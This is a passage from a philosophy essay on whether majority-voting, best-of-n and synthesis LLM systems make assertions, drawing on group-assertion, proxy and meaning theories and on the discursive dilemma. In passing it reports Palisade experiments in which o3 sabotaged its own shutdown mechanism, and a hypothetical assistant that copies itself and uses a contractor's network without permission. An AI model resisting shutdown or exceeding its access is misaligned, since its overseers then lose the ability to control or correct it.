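Townsend, in *Group assertion and group silencing*, accepts Lackey's case for group assertion and strengthens it. Nobody can retract her sister's assertions, but a new press secretary can retract what a predecessor said, which suggests that the group was the speaker. Townsend objects, however, that Lackey leaves out the audience. In a case decided by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in 2012, leaders of the Kichwa people of Sarayaku, in Ecuador, opposed oil exploration on their land. They told the court that the forest was a living whole and that there were towns and lakes beneath the ground. The court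 treated this as an expression of the community's worldview, but it treated an engineer's statements about soil erosion as claims about the soil. The leaders met all of Lackey's conditions, so on that account the Kichwa successfully asserted what they meant to. Townsend thinks the court wronged them as speakers, and that a good account must give some role to uptake, the audience's recognition of what a speaker is trying to do.

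Garibay Garcia (2025), in *Authority and group assertion*, argues against dividing group assertion into two kinds, because the division misses some assertions by research groups and includes groups that are only speaking for an individual. Three lawyers who draft a letter together for a client might illustrate the second problem. They coordinate their acts and all intend to convey the same thing, but the letter states the client's position. Garibay Garcia instead proposes a single basis for group assertion, on which one or more speakers perform a group assertion only if they exercise the authority to assert on behalf of the group.

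### Which conditions the three systems meet

The table assumes that runs of a language model can have intentions. If they can't, a composite system fails Lackey's conditions.

| Account | Condition | Vote returns A | Selector returns C | Final run writes D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lackey, coordinated | All members intend to convey the answer together | No | No | No |
| Lackey, authority-based | A spokesperson intends to convey the answer | No | No | Possibly |
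| Lackey, authority-based | The spokesperson has authority to speak for the group | No spokesperson | No spokesperson | Doubtful |
| Lackey, authority-based | The spokesperson acts in virtue of that authority | No spokesperson | No spokesperson | Depends on its instructions |
| Marsili | Someone states the answer as true and commits the group to it | States it, without committing the group | States it, without committing the group | States it, but commitment is doubtful |
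| Townsend | The audience hears an assertion | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Garibay Garcia | Someone exercises authority to assert for the group | No | No | Doubtful |

The runs are independent, so they do not coordinate. Each one, if it intends anything, intends to answer the user by itself. The runs are like ten castaways on separate islands who each write a message in the sand, and a passing pilot radios in the most common one. Most of the runs also reached a different answer from the one the user sees.

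A counting rule isn't a spokesperson, because it has no intentions. When a selector picks one trajectory, that trajectory may have intended to tell the user that C, but it wasn't speaking for the other nine. At best, the user reads that one trajectory's assertion. A judge that outputs only "Response 7" isn't a spokesperson either, because the user never sees its verdict.

The final run is the only plausible spokesperson, but it is hard to say where its authority would come from. A committee member who loses a vote has to live with the result partly because she accepted the rules when she joined, whereas the ten runs never accepted any such arrangement. Kirk Ludwig thinks a spokesperson's authority depends on acceptance by both the group and its audience, so on his view the composite system would not be asserting the answer.

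Lackey rejects the requirement. Suppose the rules of a sexist police department let its chief appoint the spokesperson, and he appoints a woman named Jane. The other officers and the public refuse to accept her, but she still speaks for the department. A recruit who joins only to undermine the department's policies doesn't accept its rules either, but is still a member.

So on Lackey's account, the runs' lack of acceptance doesn't rule out assertion by the whole system, but whatever speaks for the system still needs the authority to do so. Lackey allows that authority to come from agreement, inheritance, seizure or silence. If one protester keeps telling reporters what the crowd wants and the others never object, she gradually becomes their spokesperson. But Lackey adds that silence may not confer authority on someone when the others are unable to object, even if it leaves that person with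 power over them. The ten runs finish before there is any result to object to, so their silence doesn't confer authority.

The remaining possible source of the final run's authority is appointment, but the engineer who writes its instructions is not in the same position as the chief who appoints Jane. The chief holds an office in the department Jane speaks for, whereas the engineer works for a company, and the ten runs are not an organisation with offices to fill. If the final run has any authority, it looks more like authority to speak for the company. The example of the lawyers who draft a letter together suggests that better coordination wouldn't change this, because a group can coordinate perfectly while speaking for somebody else.

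An engineer could also tell each run that it is one of ten, that a final run will speak for them all, and that it may object to this arrangement in its reply. That would make the system more like a committee, although the user might see the same words. Lackey could accept this, since the whistleblower and the muddled spokesperson also differ only in ways their audience can't hear. It would still be surprising if one line in a prompt could create a new speaker.

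Most users take a chatbot's unqualified answer as a claim about the world, but this uptake can't show that there is a speaker. Uptake is recognition of what a speaker is trying to do, so it presupposes one. A visitor who hears a parrot say "The kettle's on" might go to make tea even though the parrot hasn't told her anything.

### A speaker made of parts without minds

Defenders can reply that all these accounts were designed for groups of people. A neuron has no intentions and authorises nobody, but a person made partly of neurons can assert things. If the composite system is one agent, it may not matter that its parts have no minds or never agreed to anything.

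*Group Speakers* (2020) similarly avoids requiring an intention to communicate. It argues that a party counts as the speaker because it has certain responsibilities. The question then is what the composite system could be responsible for, and it is hard to see how it could have responsibilities of its own without being an agent.

Christian List and Philip Pettit have developed an account of group agency that doesn't depend on what the agent is made of. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List says that an agent has states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs. He describes firms and nation-states as something like AI systems that run on people instead of electronics. The evidence that such agents exist is that social scientists can't make good sense of what a firm does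 without attributing beliefs and goals to it. Pedestrians on a street don't pass this test, and neither do villagers who merely cooperate on a shared project, since what each villager wants can explain their cooperation.

A plain voting system seems to fail the test for agency, which would count against the view that the whole system asserts. Passing the test would not be enough to make a system a speaker, since List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, allows that even a thermostat might be a trivial agent.

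List uses the term "aggregate attitude" for a summary of what individuals think, produced by a rule. For example, an opinion poll may find that most voters support a tax, but nobody concludes that the sample is an agent with an opinion about the tax. The summary depends on the rule, so there may be no fact about what a group thinks in aggregate until somebody has chosen a rule. The result of the vote over the ten trajectories fits this description well. A "corporate attitude", by contrast, is one that a group holds as an agent, as when a court holds that a law is unconstitutional.

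The explanatory test gives the same result. Given the model's answer distribution and the combining rule, anyone can calculate how often a vote will return A. They can do the same for best-of-n once they know the selector's scores. Explaining a vote in terms of its parts takes one line. A firm's behaviour also follows from what its employees do, but economists can't track every employee, so they need to talk about the firm.

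Synthesis does better, because D is not an aggregate attitude, in which the group's view on a question depends only on the members' views on that same question. The final run derived D from the reasoning in trajectories that had all reached other answers. List discusses procedures that are similar in this respect, in which a group votes on premises and derives its conclusion from them. He thinks the results may be better seen as views the group could hold if it were an agent, but that doesn't establish that it is one. In ordinary synthesis, the final run's reading of the ten texts explains D quite well, without a further believer made up of all eleven runs.

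The systems that best fit this view keep working toward a goal when parts of them fail. In the puzzle-solving system that starts new runs whenever its program doesn't fit the examples, an observer can predict that the system will try another rule without knowing which run will propose it. One could say the goal belongs to the run that writes the programs and uses the others as tools. That is harder to say about Meng and Zhang's framework, which divides assigning, solving and refuting among separate runs. If we describe that framework as looking for a solution that survives criticism, no single run does everything the description covers.

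### One bundle of beliefs and desires, or a procedure

Even if the system contains an agent, that agent might be the model, a single run or the composite. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) consider the legal side of this problem. They imagine an assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection, brings in models from other companies, and eventually uses a defence contractor's network without permission. To hold the guilty AI responsible, a court would first have to know how many AIs there were.

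They propose counting agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. They take the idea partly from John Locke, who held, in their reading, that mental states belong to the same thinker if they are disposed to interact with one another, and with no other states, in the way mental states do. It doesn't matter how many chips or copies are involved.

Shared goals can turn several apparent agents into one. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so Anna gets blamed for whatever either of them does. If Betty cares only about herself, punishing Anna won't change what Betty does. But if both are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, a court has to treat them as a single agent. The ten runs might be like the twins in the second case, with each wanting the user to have the right answer and not caring which run supplies it,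 but they would be rivals if each wanted to be the one that helps.

There is a little evidence about which is closer to the truth. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, those that already resisted shutdown did so more often. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models care about their copies. But the models may just be responding to dramatic wording. An interest in having copies survive also isn't quite the same as sharing a goal with them.

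Even if the ten runs share their goals, they don't share their beliefs. In a vote, a run that concludes A and a run that concludes B never affect each other. The counting rule only compares their answers, whereas a belief that A also rules some things out, makes others more likely and gives reasons to act. By the bundle test, a vote is a procedure applied to one bundle if the model is the better unit, or to ten if the run is. The same is true of best-of-n, although a learned selector may add a bundle of its own. In synthesis, the influence goes one way, from the ten trajectories to the final run's conclusion. When runs can criticise each other's work and respond, it goes both ways, and treating them as one bundle becomes more reasonable.

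Long conversations give defenders of this view another argument. Suppose a system takes a vote on every question and adds each winning answer to the conversation. When the user asks a follow-up, all ten new runs start from a text in which the assistant has already said A, and most will probably build on it. The earlier vote then shapes later ones, as a committee's minutes shape its next meeting. Garibay Garcia (2025), in *Groups can speak*, argues that what carries a group's belief can lie outside its members, and here the written conversation could play that role. Runs that would have answered B by themselves would reason from A, which looks a bit more like a shared belief than a tally does. But a system that draws one sample per question has the same kind of record. The conversation would then be what unifies the system over time, and it was already a candidate for the speaker without any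 appeal to groups.

Arbel and colleagues say that the bundles are very hard to find in swarms, and they propose a legal device instead, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. Humans would own it, AIs would run it, and every action that counted as the corporation's would carry a secure digital certificate. The AIs in charge would have reason to share control only with others that had the same goals, because a mistake could lose the corporation its money and computing power. They expect that A-corps would come to behave like coherent agents over time. An ordinary system that samples ten answers and counts them has no property to protect, and its runs don't choose which others to work with, so it has no similar pressure to become coherent.

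### Ten samples or eleven

If the speaker is the model together with a particular sampling procedure and combining rule, any change to these seems to make a new speaker. An engineer who raised the number of samples from ten to eleven would replace the speaker. Some voting systems stop sampling once the lead is large enough, so they might draw three samples for one question and twelve for the next. It would be absurd if the two answers came from different speakers only because the number of samples differed.

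One reply is that a group of people can change its members or rules and remain the same group. The US Supreme Court began with six justices and has had nine since 1869, and it is still the same court. A club can start requiring a two-thirds majority without becoming a different club. Lackey describes a company that has one spokesperson for some weekdays and another for the rest. When the first calls in sick and the second takes her place, the company is still the one speaking. Similarly, a composite system could remain the same system with an eleventh sample. Perhaps it could also remain the same with a new selector, even one that would have chosen B where the old one chose C, since new justices also change what a court decides.

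The same reply applies when two composite systems share all their trajectories. Suppose an engineer runs a vote and a selector on the same ten trajectories, gets A from one and C from the other, and shows each answer to a different user to compare their reactions. The two systems have then contradicted each other. Human groups with the same members can do this too. If five neighbours made up both the library committee and the board of the chess club, they could recommend a building in one role and reject it in the other. We would still count the committee and the board as two real groups.

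Groups can survive such changes because something else stays in place. A law establishes the Supreme Court and lets its membership change. The justices also treat century-old decisions as their own court's, which they can follow or overrule. Arbel and colleagues similarly say that an ordinary corporation can last after every part of it has changed because the law treats it as a single actor.

It isn't clear what would make a composite system the same speaker after it changes. The model's weights could, but then the speaker that survives is the model. The written conversation could, but only until the user starts a new one. An A-corp's certificate would if such corporations existed, since an answer would count as the corporation's however many runs had produced it. For existing products, the most obvious constant is that one company runs the system under one name. Google kept the name Deep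 Think for the version it released in February 2026, and a user who says that Deep Think has got better at mathematics relies on Google's decision to treat the old and new systems as the same product.

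## The view that the company speaks through the system, or that nobody does

If Google's decision makes the old and new Deep Think one product, perhaps Google is also the speaker. People can speak through others. When a solicitor makes an offer on a house, the offer is the client's, even if the client is unaware of it at that moment. On this view, A, C and D are all the company's assertions, regardless of which run produced them or which rule selected them.

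### Bart's daughter and Obama's spokesman

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, worked out an early version of this view for programs such as route planners. In his example, a father, Bart, sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy whole wheat flour and leaves the details to her. Lisa chooses her own words in the shop, but Bart is the one who has to answer if anyone asks why the family bought whole wheat flour. Nickel divides the speaker's role in the same way for machines. The machine supplies the content and form of the message. The force that makes the message a claim or a promise comes from the person or company that deploys the machine, or else from nobody.

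Not every machine supplies content. Nickel says a thermometer doesn't author its reading, because a designer who knows the temperature can predict what it will show. Nobody could have predicted Google's driving directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk, which ran to more than a hundred steps. By this test, the run that writes D authors something, but the counting rule doesn't, since anyone who has the ten answers can predict its result.

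In *Proxy Assertion*, Ludwig sets out the conditions required for one party's words to count as another's. The principal must authorise the proxy to speak on his behalf. The audience must understand the general practice of speaking through a representative and know that this person is the principal's representative. When Barack Obama's spokesman denied in 2017 that Obama had ordered surveillance of any US citizen, reporters knew that the denial was Obama's, and it committed him just as if he had made it himself.

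An airline that puts a chatbot on its website to quote baggage fees meets both conditions fairly well. It put the chatbot there to deal with customers on its behalf, and the customers know that. If the chatbot gives a price for a second bag, the airline has given that price. The customer has no more reason to care whether the price came from one run of the model or a vote among ten runs than whether a clerk checked with a colleague.

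A general-purpose assistant is a harder case. Someone who asks Deep Think whether a proof is sound doesn't usually take the reply to be Google's position on the proof, and may not think Google has one.

### Whether choosing the selector makes a company the speaker

A business that only rents out computers, on which customers run whatever model they like, is very unlikely to be the speaker. A company that chooses the model, the number of samples and the selector does much more to shape what the user reads. Its choice of selector alone can decide whether users of the same model mostly get C or mostly get A. If a tax adviser builds a service on another company's model and adds its own selector, the adviser is a better candidate for the speaker than the company that trained the model.

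A company can also be dishonest through its choice of selector. Nickel imagines a coffee retailer that pays the engineers of a navigation system to misstate the fastest route so that drivers pass its shops. Nickel counts the directions as insincere because the designers deliberately made the system depart from its purpose. A selector would make this easy, since all ten trajectories could be good attempts to find the fastest route, and the company would only have to score any that passed the shops slightly higher. It would then be natural to blame the company and not the model.

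But influencing an answer isn't the same as asserting it. The editor of a letters page influences what appears there without asserting what the letters say. Similarly, the company in the example chose a procedure without having a view about C.

On Ludwig's account of spokespeople who have some freedom in what they say, the principal gets credit for the gist he meant to convey and can disavow details that his intentions didn't cover. In April 2017 Donald Trump's spokesman Sean Spicer said that even Hitler hadn't sunk to using chemical weapons, and people did not take this to commit the administration. A company that runs a general assistant intends something like "give the user a good answer". That intention doesn't cover C, or even the subject of C, so the company could disavow nearly everything the system produces. Ludwig adds that a principal who knows what his spokesperson said and lets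 it stand may count as endorsing it, but nobody at the company reads most of the answers.

A principal can also give someone the power to commit him to things he has never considered, as with a general power of attorney. A company could give its assistant this power and announce that it stands behind every answer. But companies commonly warn users that the answers may be wrong.

In one respect, voting strengthens the case that the company is speaking, because it makes answers more consistent. Suppose 60% of a model's runs end in "yes" and 40% in "no". If each user gets a single run, two users who ask the same question will get opposite answers 48% of the time. If each user gets the majority answer from a separate set of 101 runs, that falls to about 4%. A company that tells one customer yes and the next no can hardly have a position, and voting mostly removes that problem. It would still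 be odd to call the result the company's position if nobody at the company had adopted it.

### Two objections to treating chatbots as proxies

Williams and Bayne first object that a typical conversation with a chatbot has no clear principal. They contrast it with a case from the philosophers Green and Michel, in which a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses every fine the system issues. The department is a principal, but few chatbots people use have anything like this standing endorsement. Combining samples doesn't change much, because the company can make all the extra decisions this requires without endorsing any particular answer.

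Their other objection, taken from Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, is that "proxy" can mean two things. A proxy who reads out another person's script is only a conduit. A proxy with more freedom makes her own assertions about what the principal believes, and hearers can blame her if she gets that wrong. Treating a chatbot as a conduit ignores how much it does, but treating it as the freer kind of proxy means showing that it understands what it says and has the mental states that assertion needs, and the proxy view was supposed to avoid having to show this.

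Combining samples makes both options less attractive. A counting rule is a perfect conduit, but the company gave it no text to pass on, and the ten runs gave it three different answers. The run that writes D has plenty of freedom in what it writes, but its task is to solve the user's problem, and D contains no claim about what the company believes.

A vote can still be a way of speaking for someone. Suppose Bart sends ten children to the shop and tells the shopkeeper to sell him whichever flour most of them ask for. Bart has ordered that flour, even if no single child could have ordered it for him. The arrangement works because Bart set it up and the shopkeeper knows about it, as Ludwig requires. So the proxy view seems right about the airline and the police department, regardless of how their systems combine samples, but it is much less convincing for an assistant that answers questions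 about anything.

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr thinks proxies can't solve the problem, because the commitments that come with speech run from the speaker to a particular hearer. If a neighbour tells Ravi that the bank is open on Sundays, she owes it to Ravi to be right. When a voice assistant gets the time of a film wrong, the user complains to the assistant, and the assistant apologises. Löhr concludes that the responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot. Either we widen our notion of responsibility to allow this, which Löhr prefers, or we accept that chatbots don't really speak.

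One could reply that customers also shout at ticket machines, which doesn't show that the machines owe them anything. This reply leaves open the proxy view, that the company speaks through the system, but it also lends some support to the view that nobody has spoken.

### Nothing to lose

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that something can assert only if it meets two requirements. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, which means roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. A model further trained for correctness may meet the first but fails the second.

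Williams and Bayne explain the second requirement as three conditions: hearers must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn defend the last condition with an imaginary thermometer. It has a button that people press when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses it cleans and recalibrates itself. The thermometer meets the first two conditions, but it seems wrong to say that it asserts anything or that pressing the button is a sanction.

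Whether a system meets the descriptive requirement can depend on how it combines samples. Engineers use voting to raise accuracy, so A has a descriptive function at least as clearly as a single sample does. If a preference model picked C, the function of that choice was closer to pleasing people. All three systems do equally badly on the other requirement. An engineer could let users report wrong answers and give less weight to the models or selectors that produced them, but this would only be a more elaborate version of the thermometer's button.

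The company has something to lose, since its customers may leave. This shows that the company could assert the answer, which nobody doubted, but not that it did so.

The argument's strength depends on what counts as having something to lose. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about some features of itself or its surroundings. Palisade's shutdown experiments are only weak evidence that some models do care. Even if a run in one of these systems did care about its credibility, it would usually end before anyone could complain.

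### Make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless and that users treat them as meaningful in a kind of game. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him build it, yet she asked him to leave the room while she used it. Weizenbaum attributed this to delusion. Mallory thinks she was more like someone who cries at a death on stage, and that the words on the screen were props, like a banana that an actor uses as a dagger.

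People can learn about the real world from such games. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines a boot, and so finds out where the town is. Mallory thinks calculators work in a similar way. We "ask" them for a sum and they "answer", though nobody thinks a calculator can talk.

This accounts neatly for the ten trajectories. In the game, a single assistant tells the user that A. The six runs that ended in something else aren't part of the story, just as an author's rejected drafts aren't part of a novel. But a user who wants the truth would want to know about them. Displaying "4 of 10 runs" gives her better evidence, though it makes the fiction of one confident speaker harder to maintain.

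Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's account makes a chatbot only a more convincing prop than a calculator, whereas they think it really is closer to using language as people do. Someone who asks a chatbot about the dose of a medicine also probably isn't pretending anything. Mallory's main argument is that if users aren't pretending, they are deluded on an enormous scale. But many users probably have no settled view about whether anything has spoken to them. They rely on the answer because earlier ones turned out well, and that requires neither false belief nor pretence.

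### Words without meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, also deny that the outputs mean anything. They argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if someone produces them with the right intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

For the first step, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would still judge her statement false, so her intention must settle what "bat" meant. They extend this to all words, arguing that any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages, and that only a speaker's intentions and beliefs about what words mean, which needn't be conscious, tie it to one of them.

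For the second step, they point out that a model works on numbers that stand for tokens. The same design can process proteins or brain scans, with nothing to indicate which the numbers represent. The token "bat" gets the same number whether the text is about caves or cricket. They also argue that because a model samples its words at random, it can give inconsistent answers when asked the same question twice. By contrast, if someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she can choose among many wordings, but they all express what she believes.

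The ten trajectories illustrate that inconsistency well, but voting is a partial answer to the argument. If one answer has a clear lead, repeated votes will keep returning it while the reasoning behind it varies, which is much more like Sita. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the engineer added this consistency from outside, since the counting rule would work just as well on meaningless strings.

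The point about "bat" is weaker than it looks, because a model processes each token using the earlier ones, so its internal numbers for "bat" soon differ between a text about caves and one about cricket. *Denotation Without Answerability*, a blog post, replies more generally that a description of neurons firing doesn't mention intentions either, though people have them.

Anyone who holds that the outputs are meaningless has to explain why they are so useful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare them to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to have the shape of an English sentence. A passer-by reads the trail as if a competent speaker had written it, and so gives it what they call ersatz meaning. Reading a chatbot's output this way often leads to true beliefs. Treating the outputs as meaningless also removes the contradiction among A, B and C, because meaningless strings can't contradict one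 another.

Even if they are right, someone could still use the strings to make an assertion. Mallory mentions Herman Cappelen's example of finding a written request for money on the ground and using it to ask people for a quarter. Cappelen thinks the request would be real even if the writing turned out to be spilled ink. Similarly, a company could print D in an advertisement and vouch for it. So the argument counts against the model, the selector and the final run as speakers, but not against a company that adopts the answer.

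### Toddlers and proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne reject both fictionalism and the proxy view in favour of a middle category, the proto-asserter. Their example is a toddler who says "zoo!" when asked what she did today. It isn't clear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She partly understands the word, has some idea of what other people know, and can learn from correction. She is a proto-asserter in the way that a child who can take a few unsteady steps is almost a walker. Green and Michel disagree because they think promising and asserting can't happen by degrees.

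Williams and Bayne think chatbots, like toddlers, are proto-asserters, though with different strengths. A chatbot is better than a toddler at following the norms of assertion. Researchers have found patterns inside two of Meta's LLaMA models that track whether a statement is true, and changing those patterns made the models treat false statements as true. Other experiments found internal states that work somewhat like an intention to carry out a task, such as translating into Spanish. Models were less reliable at reasoning about what people know.

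These features belong to a model working on a text, and a system that combines samples runs a model in several places. If ten toddlers come back from an outing and four say "zoo", three say "park" and three say "pool", a parent might write "zoo" on a chart. A plain vote is like the chart, which hasn't proto-asserted anything, though each toddler may have. At best, the user reads a copy of what four runs proto-asserted, and none of those runs helped decide to show it to her. With a selector, the best candidate for the proto-asserter is the run that wrote C. With synthesis, it is the final run, which has the relevant features and also writes the words that reach the user.

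Adding up the features of all the parts does not show that the whole system is the proto-asserter. A nurse and her thermometer together have all the features of an asserter, but only the nurse tells the patient that he has a fever.

### Reading an answer like a poll or a gauge

People learn a lot from things nobody has said. Suppose 200 visitors to a fair guess how many sweets are in a jar, and their guesses average 1,340. That average may be the best estimate available, even though perhaps no one guessed it and it isn't anybody's claim about the jar. If the stallholder announces it, she asserts only that the guesses averaged 1,340. A polling firm likewise reports how people answered without claiming they were right.

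Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, uses the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between informants, who tell us things, and indicators, from which we can tell things for ourselves. Almotahari suggests that language models may be more like reliable clocks than like people who give their word. Someone who cooperates in a conversation cares about getting things right for the other person, which is a form of respect and calls for respect in return. Almotahari holds that we don't owe current models such respect, and infers that they don't have it for us. Someone who thinks models do take users' aims into account could reverse the argument and conclude that we owe models respect.

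The comparison with an indicator doesn't depend on that argument, and it suits a plain vote well. The system could display "A 4, B 3, C 3", which is all the information the vote used. The company would then be asserting that the runs produced these counts, which would be true even if A were false. To judge from the counts whether A is true, a reader would need to know how often answers with four votes out of ten had been right in the past, just as she needs some reason to trust a gauge.

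But if she treats A as a reading, she has nobody's word to rely on. When a friend tells her something, she can rely on the friend's word, and the friend has let her down if it was careless. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a forum post, says that people who assert something in public should stake some of their reputation on it. Nobody does that for a gauge's reading. If the reading is wrong, she can complain that the maker sold her a bad gauge, but that complaint is about a product, and it may fail if the gauge is as accurate as the maker promised. A gauge also doesn't give reasons or take anything back. And if she tells a colleague that the answer is A, she can't pass the responsibility back to whoever told her, because she may be the first person to assert it.

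The comparison with a gauge is less suitable for a synthesised reply. Suppose the final run produces the reply, "I checked both methods, and each contains a slip. The answer is D." No gauge displays anything like the first sentence, which reports something the writer supposedly did and gives the reader a reason to accept D. That sentence also doesn't read as the company speaking. Ludwig notes that if Obama's spokesman had said "neither I nor any White House official under me", people would have taken him to be talking about himself. By the same rule, the "I" in the reply should refer to whatever checked the methods, and nobody at the company checked them.

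Some systems that vote also show the user a full reply, with an "I" and an explanation, so the comparison fits only the answer they counted. A reader of D could also take the answer and ignore the rest, but she would then be ignoring the account of the two slips, which is the part she could check for herself.

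## Whether anything in the system can defend, explain or withdraw the answer

Suppose the reader checks the two slips, finds that one was not a slip, and writes back to say so. On the commitment view of assertion, whoever told her D now owes her a defence, an explanation or a retraction. Williams and Bayne think advanced chatbots already handle such challenges impressively, though far from perfectly. But when a system combines samples, the runs that produced the answer have ended before the challenge arrives, and they may not have shared a reason for the answer.

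### Answers that win and reasons that lose

A tenant asks whether her landlord owes her the deposit. Under her contract, the deposit is due if and only if she gave a month's notice and left the flat undamaged. She uploads her emails and photographs, and the system examines them in three trajectories.

| Trajectory | Notice in time? | Flat undamaged? | Deposit due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
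| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each trajectory is consistent. The system votes on the final answers and tells her that the deposit is not due. If she then asks whether her notice was in time and whether she left the flat undamaged, it votes on each question and answers yes to both. She can now use those two answers to refute the first. Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges, and philosophers call it the discursive dilemma.

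Unanimous agreement doesn't prevent the problem. Suppose a driver asks whether he can get a parking fine cancelled. The rules allow it if the sign was hidden, the meter was broken or the ticket has the wrong date.

| Trajectory | Sign hidden? | Meter broken? | Wrong date? | Cancel the fine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
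| Majority | No | No | No | Yes |

All three trajectories say yes, but each reason for saying yes is rejected by two of them. List and Pettit (2002) describe a similar case in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Three employees vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each would agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three vote no, even though two of the three accept each condition.

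The parking example assumes that each trajectory checks all three grounds. A real trajectory that finds the sign hidden may well stop there and never mention the meter. In that case the other trajectories have not rejected its reason, and the driver may have three good grounds instead of none, even though the vote is the same in both cases.

### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. They consider any rule that takes each participant's yes-or-no judgments on a set of connected claims and returns a set for the group. The claims must include at least two independent ones, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its denial. No such rule can always produce complete and consistent judgments that include whatever follows from them, if it also meets three conditions:

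- Universal domain: it works for every combination of rational individual judgments.
- Anonymity: it gives every participant equal weight.
- Systematicity: it treats every claim alike, so two claims with the same pattern of support get the same verdict.

The deposit example proves this for three trajectories. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts a claim can depend only on how many trajectories accept it. One trajectory accepts "the deposit is due" and two accept its denial, and the group must accept exactly one of these claims. If it accepts the denial, it must also accept that the notice was in time and that the flat was undamaged, since each of those claims also has two supporters. Together they imply that the deposit is due, which contradicts the denial. If the group instead accepts that the deposit is due, it can't accept any claim with two supporters, so it doesn't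 accept that the notice was in time, even though this follows from the deposit being due.

Every way of combining trajectories therefore has a drawback. A plain vote counts only the final answers, which makes it what List and Pettit call conclusion-driven. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, rules of this kind are always consistent but leave everything except the conclusions undecided. The vote avoids contradiction because it produces no collective view about notice or damage, so it contains no reason to give the tenant who asks why the deposit isn't due.

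The premise-driven alternative is to take a majority vote on each premise and deduce the conclusion from the results. The answer is then that the tenant gets her deposit, supported by two reasons that each won a majority. But the driver has to pay his fine, although the conclusion in all three trajectories was that he could get it cancelled. This makes the answer easier to defend but harder to attribute to any one trajectory.

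Neither method is always more accurate. Suppose each of three trajectories judges each premise correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. If both premises in the deposit example are true, voting on the conclusion gives the right answer about 70% of the time and voting on the premises about 80%. If only one is true, voting on the conclusion is right about 93% of the time and voting on the premises about 91%.

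The theorem does not apply to a selector that returns one whole trajectory, including its reasons. The system's judgment on notice then depends on which trajectory scored highest, not on how many accepted it, so systematicity fails. A final run can also fall outside the theorem, since it can settle the premises itself.

Majority voting over an odd number of trajectories gives consistent judgments if the trajectories can be lined up so that, on every claim, all those that accept it are on one side of all those that reject it. The majority's judgments are then exactly those of the middle trajectory. A system could show the user that trajectory, whose reasons would be the majority's reasons.

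### How often the reasons differ or fail

Trajectories that agree on an answer often reach it through different reasoning. In *Reasoning Consensus*, Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four open models write three trajectories each for questions in law, medicine, science, logic and story interpretation. Another model split the trajectories into steps, and the system merged steps that meant the same thing. The best-supported line of reasoning for an answer and another line for the same answer shared a median of only 29% of their steps.

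Low overlap needn't mean that anything is wrong. On one science question, four trajectories calculated a probability from an inner product and four from a ratio of lengths, and someone who accepts one method would normally accept the other. The difference between the parking trajectories is worse, because each denies what the others rely on. Counting shared steps can't distinguish these cases, but a researcher could do so by showing each trajectory's argument to continuations of the others and asking whether the argument is sound.

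Correct answers can also come with faulty reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 that reached the right answer, 24 contained a false step. The labels mark only where the first false step occurs, so they don't show how much the argument for the answer depended on it. The count is also rough, because physicists and AI annotators agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, and the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 labels.

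*Reasoning Jury* (2026) had a panel of models look for defects in the model nemotron-3-super's AIME 2026 solutions. The panel flagged an average of about one defect per solution when the final answer was right and almost five when it was wrong. It considered an average of 0.17 defects fatal in solutions with right answers and 2.31 in those with wrong answers. Someone who challenges a correct answer will therefore usually find a decent argument behind it, though the part she reads may contain a mistake.

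The system could defend an answer by pointing to the size of the majority. That is some evidence, but it may be weaker for reasoning models than it looks. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. They matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on MATH-500, the rate rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also made the models wrong much less often, but when they were wrong, their runs were more likely to agree on the same mistake.

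### Letting the reasons count

Some methods try to use the reasoning as well as the answers. Parulekar and colleagues give every merged step $c$ a weight

$$W(c) = \alpha(c) \cdot \max_h \phi(h)$$

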